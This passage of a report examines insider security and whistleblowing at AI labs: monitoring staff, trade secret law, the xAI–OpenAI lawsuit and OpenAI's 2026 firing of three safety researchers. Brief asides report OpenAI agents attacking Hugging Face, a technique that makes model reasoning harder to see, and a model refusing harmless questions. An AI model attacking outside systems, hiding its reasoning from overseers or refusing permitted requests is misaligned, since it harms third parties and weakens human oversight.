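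The agencies then shared information more widely, and Manning and Snowden each copied huge numbers of files. Neither sharing nor secrecy is safe by default, so a lab has to estimate the harm each would do for a particular dataset.

### What is known about AI labs

No AI company appears to have published figures on duplicated work, slower debugging or safety staff who could not get data. The reports that OpenAI's information tenting slowed collaboration come from unnamed people. The evidence from Apple is also anecdotal. For years, Apple did not let its AI researchers publish, and outsiders often blamed this policy for its trouble hiring them. Apple changed the policy in 2016, but it also had other disadvantages, so it is unclear how much the secrecy mattered.

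Still, compartments could cause problems. Suppose a new model refuses harmless questions about flu vaccines. An engineer who can't open the virus examples might spend a week adjusting the training software, when a biologist reading 50 examples would notice that many reference answers refuse too much.

Secrecy's effect on safety testing is a more serious concern. A tester who can't check whether test questions are also in the training data may trust a refusal that the model learned only for those exact questions. A program in a closed environment can compare the two sets and report only how many questions overlap, so the tester doesn't need to read all the data.

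### Ways to reduce the cost

The measure with the most support is to record less about people. Ravid and colleagues found that employees had better attitudes towards monitoring that was less invasive and more transparent. In a 2001 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Bradley Alge, people thought monitoring was fairer and less of an invasion of privacy when it covered only activities relevant to the job. A lab can monitor the data instead of the person by logging each time someone opens or exports a virus example, without recording everything else they type. The lab then also has fewer personal records to lose.

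The same research supports telling staff about monitoring, and deterrence requires it anyway. But monitored workers were more stressed even when the monitoring was open.

The evidence on limiting the purpose of monitoring is mixed. In the 2020 version of their work, Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance, but Holt and colleagues found that a justification did not make up for heavy monitoring. A stated purpose is more believable if the company also makes other uses difficult. For example, it could keep security logs where line managers can't open them, and delete them after a fixed period unless they are needed for an investigation.

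Some experimental evidence supports consulting staff about monitoring. Alge's participants also judged monitoring fairer when they had a say in it. Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring weakened people's sense of responsibility less when they felt their employer treated them justly. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a legal right to a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Meta's employees predicted the exposure of their data weeks before it happened, so consulting them earlier might also have improved security.

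There appears to be no study of how the speed of access approval affects research, but rough arithmetic suggests that it matters a lot. Suppose a lab cuts the number of people who can open a dataset from 2,000 to 50, and the other 1,950 make 5,000 requests a year for extracts or results. If each request takes two days and the researcher loses half a day of work, the lab loses 2,500 working days a year, or about 11 person-years. At $500,000 per person-year, that is about $5.7 million.

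Suppose a theft would cost the lab $20 million. If each person has a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 of stealing the data, the smaller group reduces the chance of a theft from 63% to 2.5%, which is worth about $12 million a year, more than the restriction costs. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the benefit is less than $2 million, and the restriction costs more than it saves.

If the lab answers requests within two hours, and the researcher loses only half an hour to each, the yearly cost falls to about $0.7 million, and the restriction is worthwhile at either level of risk. All these figures are invented, but a lab could measure some of the real ones by recording how long requests take and how many it refuses. It could then estimate the cost of secrecy and compare it with the risk of a leak.

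Little direct evidence supports independent oversight of monitoring. Meta's internal review did not prevent the exposure, which is a reason to have someone outside the programme check where the data actually goes. That person could also check who had searched the monitoring records and whether each search had a security reason. No one has tested whether this would make employees trust the monitoring more.

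## What must be proved before an insider is punished, and how are whistleblowers protected?

A company can use logs, fingerprints and alerts to identify a suspect, but how strong its evidence must be depends on what it does next. A US company can dismiss an employee on evidence too weak to win a lawsuit, and a criminal conviction may require stronger evidence still. The low standard for dismissal makes it easy to remove a thief, but also lets a company call a whistleblower a leaker without showing anyone its evidence.

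### From suspicion to conviction

Most US employment is "at will", including in California, where many AI companies are based. The employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, without having to prove anything. Some contracts, however, allow dismissal only for good cause. In Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall (1998), the California Supreme Court held that an employer with such a contract must reach a reasonable conclusion in good faith, after a proper investigation in which the employee can respond. The dismissal can be lawful even if that conclusion turns out to be wrong. German employers can dismiss someone on strong suspicion, but must hear the employee first.

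To win a civil lawsuit, a company must show that its claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, prosecutors must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. US courts avoid defining this standard as a percentage, though judges in surveys have often put it at 90% or more. For trade secret theft, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. Ding's espionage convictions were overturned for lack of evidence about his intent.

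Suppose somebody leaks a grading rubric, and investigators run a check that flags 90% of leakers and 5% of innocent people. How much a flag proves depends on how many people had opened the rubric:

| People who opened the rubric | Chance that a flagged person is the leaker |
|---|---|
| 6 | 78% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 60 | 23% |

With six people, the 78% chance that the flagged person is responsible would be enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction. A second, independent check that was equally accurate and flagged the same person would raise that chance to about 98%. With 20 people, a single flag would fall just short of the civil standard. A California company could usually dismiss the flagged person in all three cases, but with 60 people the chance of having the right person is only 23%, so it would probably dismiss the wrong one. A 23% chance is a good reason to question someone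 and suspend their access to the data for a few days, but not to dismiss them.

### What makes training data a trade secret

The main US civil law on trade secrets is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Information is a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The owner must also show misappropriation, which includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. Disclosing or using such a secret without permission is also misappropriation.

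Access controls therefore also serve as legal evidence. A list of cleared staff, consistent labels, signed confidentiality agreements and a log of refused requests all help to show that a company took reasonable measures to keep its information secret. The measures don't have to be perfect. The jury convicted Ding even though his lawyers argued that Google's were too lax. But a supplier that leaves instructions open to anyone with the link may struggle to show that they were secret. Fingerprinting each recipient's copy of a file also helps, because it is evidence that the company meant to keep the file secret.

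Trade secret law protects some kinds of sensitive training data better than others. Demonstrations and rubrics fit well because their value comes from rivals not having them. Hazardous data qualifies only if it has commercial value, however dangerous it is. People whose conversations appear in a dataset have to rely on privacy law.

A company has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If it keeps detailed logs that nobody reads, a defendant could argue that the three years began long before anyone noticed the theft.

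A memorised rubric can still be a trade secret, but an expert's general skill cannot. The Act does not let a court bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know, and California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same definition, including the requirement of reasonable steps to keep the information secret. National courts apply it, and their standards of proof differ. A German civil judge has to be convinced that a fact is true, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not".

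### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

Before a US company can prove anything against a rival, its complaint must allege facts that make misuse plausible. If the complaint does this, the company can normally demand the rival's documents and question its staff, a process called discovery. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, but its case never got past the complaint.

xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. On 24 February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She wrote that it pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). A former employee who keeps xAI's files may be liable for keeping them, but that does not show that OpenAI received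 or used them.

xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused in March because xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

The amended complaint focused on how OpenAI recruited Xuechen Li, the engineer whom xAI accuses of copying its files. Lin dismissed it on 15 June, and this time xAI could not amend it. She ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's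 engineers knew he might have done so.

Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, said xAI had to show that OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets. The Act is slightly broader, since knowingly acquiring a stolen secret is enough even if it is never used, but xAI did not show that OpenAI had done that either.

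These rulings protect workers as well as rivals, because engineers have to be able to describe their experience in an interview. But they also make it hard for a company whose data really was stolen to prove that a rival used it. The rival holds most of the evidence, and the company needs some evidence of its own before a court will let it examine the rival's.

### What a dataset watermark could add

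A dataset watermark could help with this problem because a company can test a rival's public model before it sues. A very low p-value would be evidence about the rival's own product, and xAI had no such evidence. But a watermark would help only if the rival had trained on the data, and xAI's case was largely about source code.

The company would still have to show that the rival knew, or had reason to know, that the data was stolen. If the company sends its test results to the rival before suing, the rival can hardly claim ignorance if it uses the data after that.

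It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a dataset watermark as evidence of training. US courts have considered simpler planted marks, and in two well-known cases the marks revealed the copying but the owner still lost. In one, the phone company Rural put fictitious entries in its directory, and four of them appeared in a directory published by Feist. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that Feist had not infringed Rural's copyright, because copyright does not protect a plain alphabetical list of names and numbers.

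Genius, a song lyrics website, marked its lyrics with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and said it found the pattern in Google's search results. The courts dismissed its lawsuit because its claims amounted to copyright claims, and Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. Neither decision depended on how reliable the marks were.

If a company offered a watermark test as expert evidence, a US federal judge would first decide whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert ruling, judges can consider the method's error rate, whether anyone has tested it, and whether specialists have reviewed and accepted it. Canaries should do well on error rate, but a test whose formula gives odd results on clean models would be easier to challenge.

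### How should a company handle the evidence?

As soon as a company suspects someone, it should copy the relevant logs to storage that neither the suspect nor the usual administrators can alter. Many systems delete old logs automatically, and the deleted entries might have cleared the suspect. The company should also record a checksum for each file and the name of everyone who handles the copies.

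Britain's Horizon scandal shows the harm that unchecked computer records can do. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed shortfalls in their accounts. The software was faulty, but English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The accused had little access to the records that could have provided that evidence.

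An investigator's report should give the method's error rate and explain how it was measured. It should separately state the chance that someone other than the account holder took the file.

A second examiner should repeat the analysis without knowing the first one's answer. In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after an examiner matched his fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings. Other examiners confirmed the match, but they knew what the first had concluded. Spanish police then identified a different man, and Mayfield was released after two weeks. To avoid this, a company can give the second examiner the leaked file and every recipient's code without saying whom it suspects.

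The accused should see the evidence and have time to answer it before the company decides, since they may know that a teammate borrowed the laptop or that a manager asked for the export. The company also has to check their explanation with someone else, as the Société Générale case showed. Someone who did not run the investigation should then make the decision.

### OpenAI's dismissals of researchers

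In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He suggested that OpenAI had other motives, because he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written a memo criticising the company's security. The blogger thezvi warns in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side. OpenAI later said the security concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. Much less is public about Izmailov's case, including what he allegedly leaked.

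The dismissals of October 2026 followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information described a technique used in OpenAI's Astra model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month its security team called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the messaging app Signal. This account comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

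OpenAI suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). It fired all three on 1 October.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its first statement, in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), described a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published specific accusations.

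The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and each describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
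- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
- Wang says the reason she got was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

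Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, since many people use them for privacy. They also delete the record that could have proved or disproved a leak. It is unclear whether OpenAI used its tool for finding leakers in this case. If Wang's account is correct, a permission that expired when her recruiting work ended would have prevented that part of the dispute.

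Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

OpenAI staff have complained about such pressure before. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

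### Which warnings does the law protect?

No general US law protects private-sector employees who warn about a dangerous but legal AI system. The table compares the main existing protections with the leading federal proposal.

| Law | Who has protection | Warnings it covers | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone who discloses a trade secret, including contractors | Suspected violations of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal |
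| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | State and federal authorities; managers and certain colleagues |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and former staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer and authorities; the public in limited cases |
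| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI employees; also contractors in a version attached to a defence bill | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers | The employer and government |

The trade secret immunity prevents a company from suing a whistleblower over the disclosure itself, but it does not stop the company from firing them or excuse someone who broke into a system to get the documents. Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from employees whose agreements omit it.

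SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bans retaliation by developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Late amendments narrowed whom the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A contractor who writes hazardous examples for a supplier would probably not be protected.

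SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show only that the warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This standard lies between the usual civil and criminal ones. The EU directive also makes the employer justify the dismissal once the employee shows that they made a report and were then dismissed.

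These laws would probably not protect someone for sending information to a researcher like Greenblatt, who is neither an official nor the sender's lawyer. SB 53 might protect the three researchers for concerns they raised inside OpenAI if those concerns were about a catastrophic risk.

The federal proposal would cover more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and companies could not force disputes into private arbitration. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. It is unclear whether the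 whistleblower amendment will survive. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Another federal draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), could weaken state protections by overriding state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, those laws could include SB 53.

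### Legal limits on monitoring

US employers can generally monitor their own computers and accounts if they tell staff, but they have less freedom with personal devices. California generally bars employers from asking to see an employee's personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation and use them only for that investigation. If this law applied to OpenAI's requests to see Signal chats, the legality of those requests would depend on why the company suspected the people it asked.

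Federal labour law also protects non-management employees who discuss pay and working conditions with each other, so a company may not use its leak-detection software to watch union organisers.

European limits on monitoring are stricter. Under EU data protection law, monitoring must be necessary and proportionate, and an employee's consent usually does not count because the employee can hardly refuse. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled in 2017 that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer read his private chats and fired him. The Romanian courts had not checked whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

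In 2019 the same court accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket. The manager had found large losses, and the cameras filmed only the checkout area for ten days. An AI company in Europe would therefore take less legal risk by searching the logs of 60 people who opened a leaked file than by reading everyone's messages in case something turned up.

### Can tracing and whistleblowing coexist?

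Documents make a whistleblower's warning credible, but tracing tools are designed to track documents. An employee who knows that every export carries a code identifying them may decide to say nothing. The three fired researchers say their dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and no study seems to have measured whether tracing reduces warnings at AI companies. Their claim is still plausible, because deterrence depends on people expecting to be caught, and potential whistleblowers expect this as much as potential thieves do.

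Some executives also misuse investigations. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a new hire. British regulators fined him £642,430. An AI company's fingerprints and access logs would make a search like his much more likely to succeed.

Tracing is arguably compatible with protecting whistleblowers, because they don't need to be untraceable if the law protects their disclosures. A regulator that receives a marked document in confidence has no reason to return it to the company, so nobody reads the mark. The company still has its access logs, but it can forbid staff to search them for people who contacted an authority. It can also require an independent lawyer to check, before each leak investigation, whether the disclosure looks protected. Tracing may also help honest staff by showing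 that the copy a newspaper received was not theirs.

This argument is convincing for reports to authorities about matters the law covers. It is much weaker for legal but dangerous projects and for warnings to the public. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to punish people who publish risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". Companies have good reason to resist a promise that broad, since it could cover someone who publishes the 20,000 virus examples to prove they are dangerous. A narrower promise could cover warnings about a risk but exclude hazardous data, personal records and anything else the warning does not need.

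Contractors handle much of the data but have the weakest position. According to the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, OpenAI requires its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and US senators have asked whether it follows the same rules itself. A supplier's channel may be of little use to a worker with a concern about the lab, because the lab is the supplier's customer. A lab could let contractors report directly to a member of its board, and promise not to ask the supplier who made a report.
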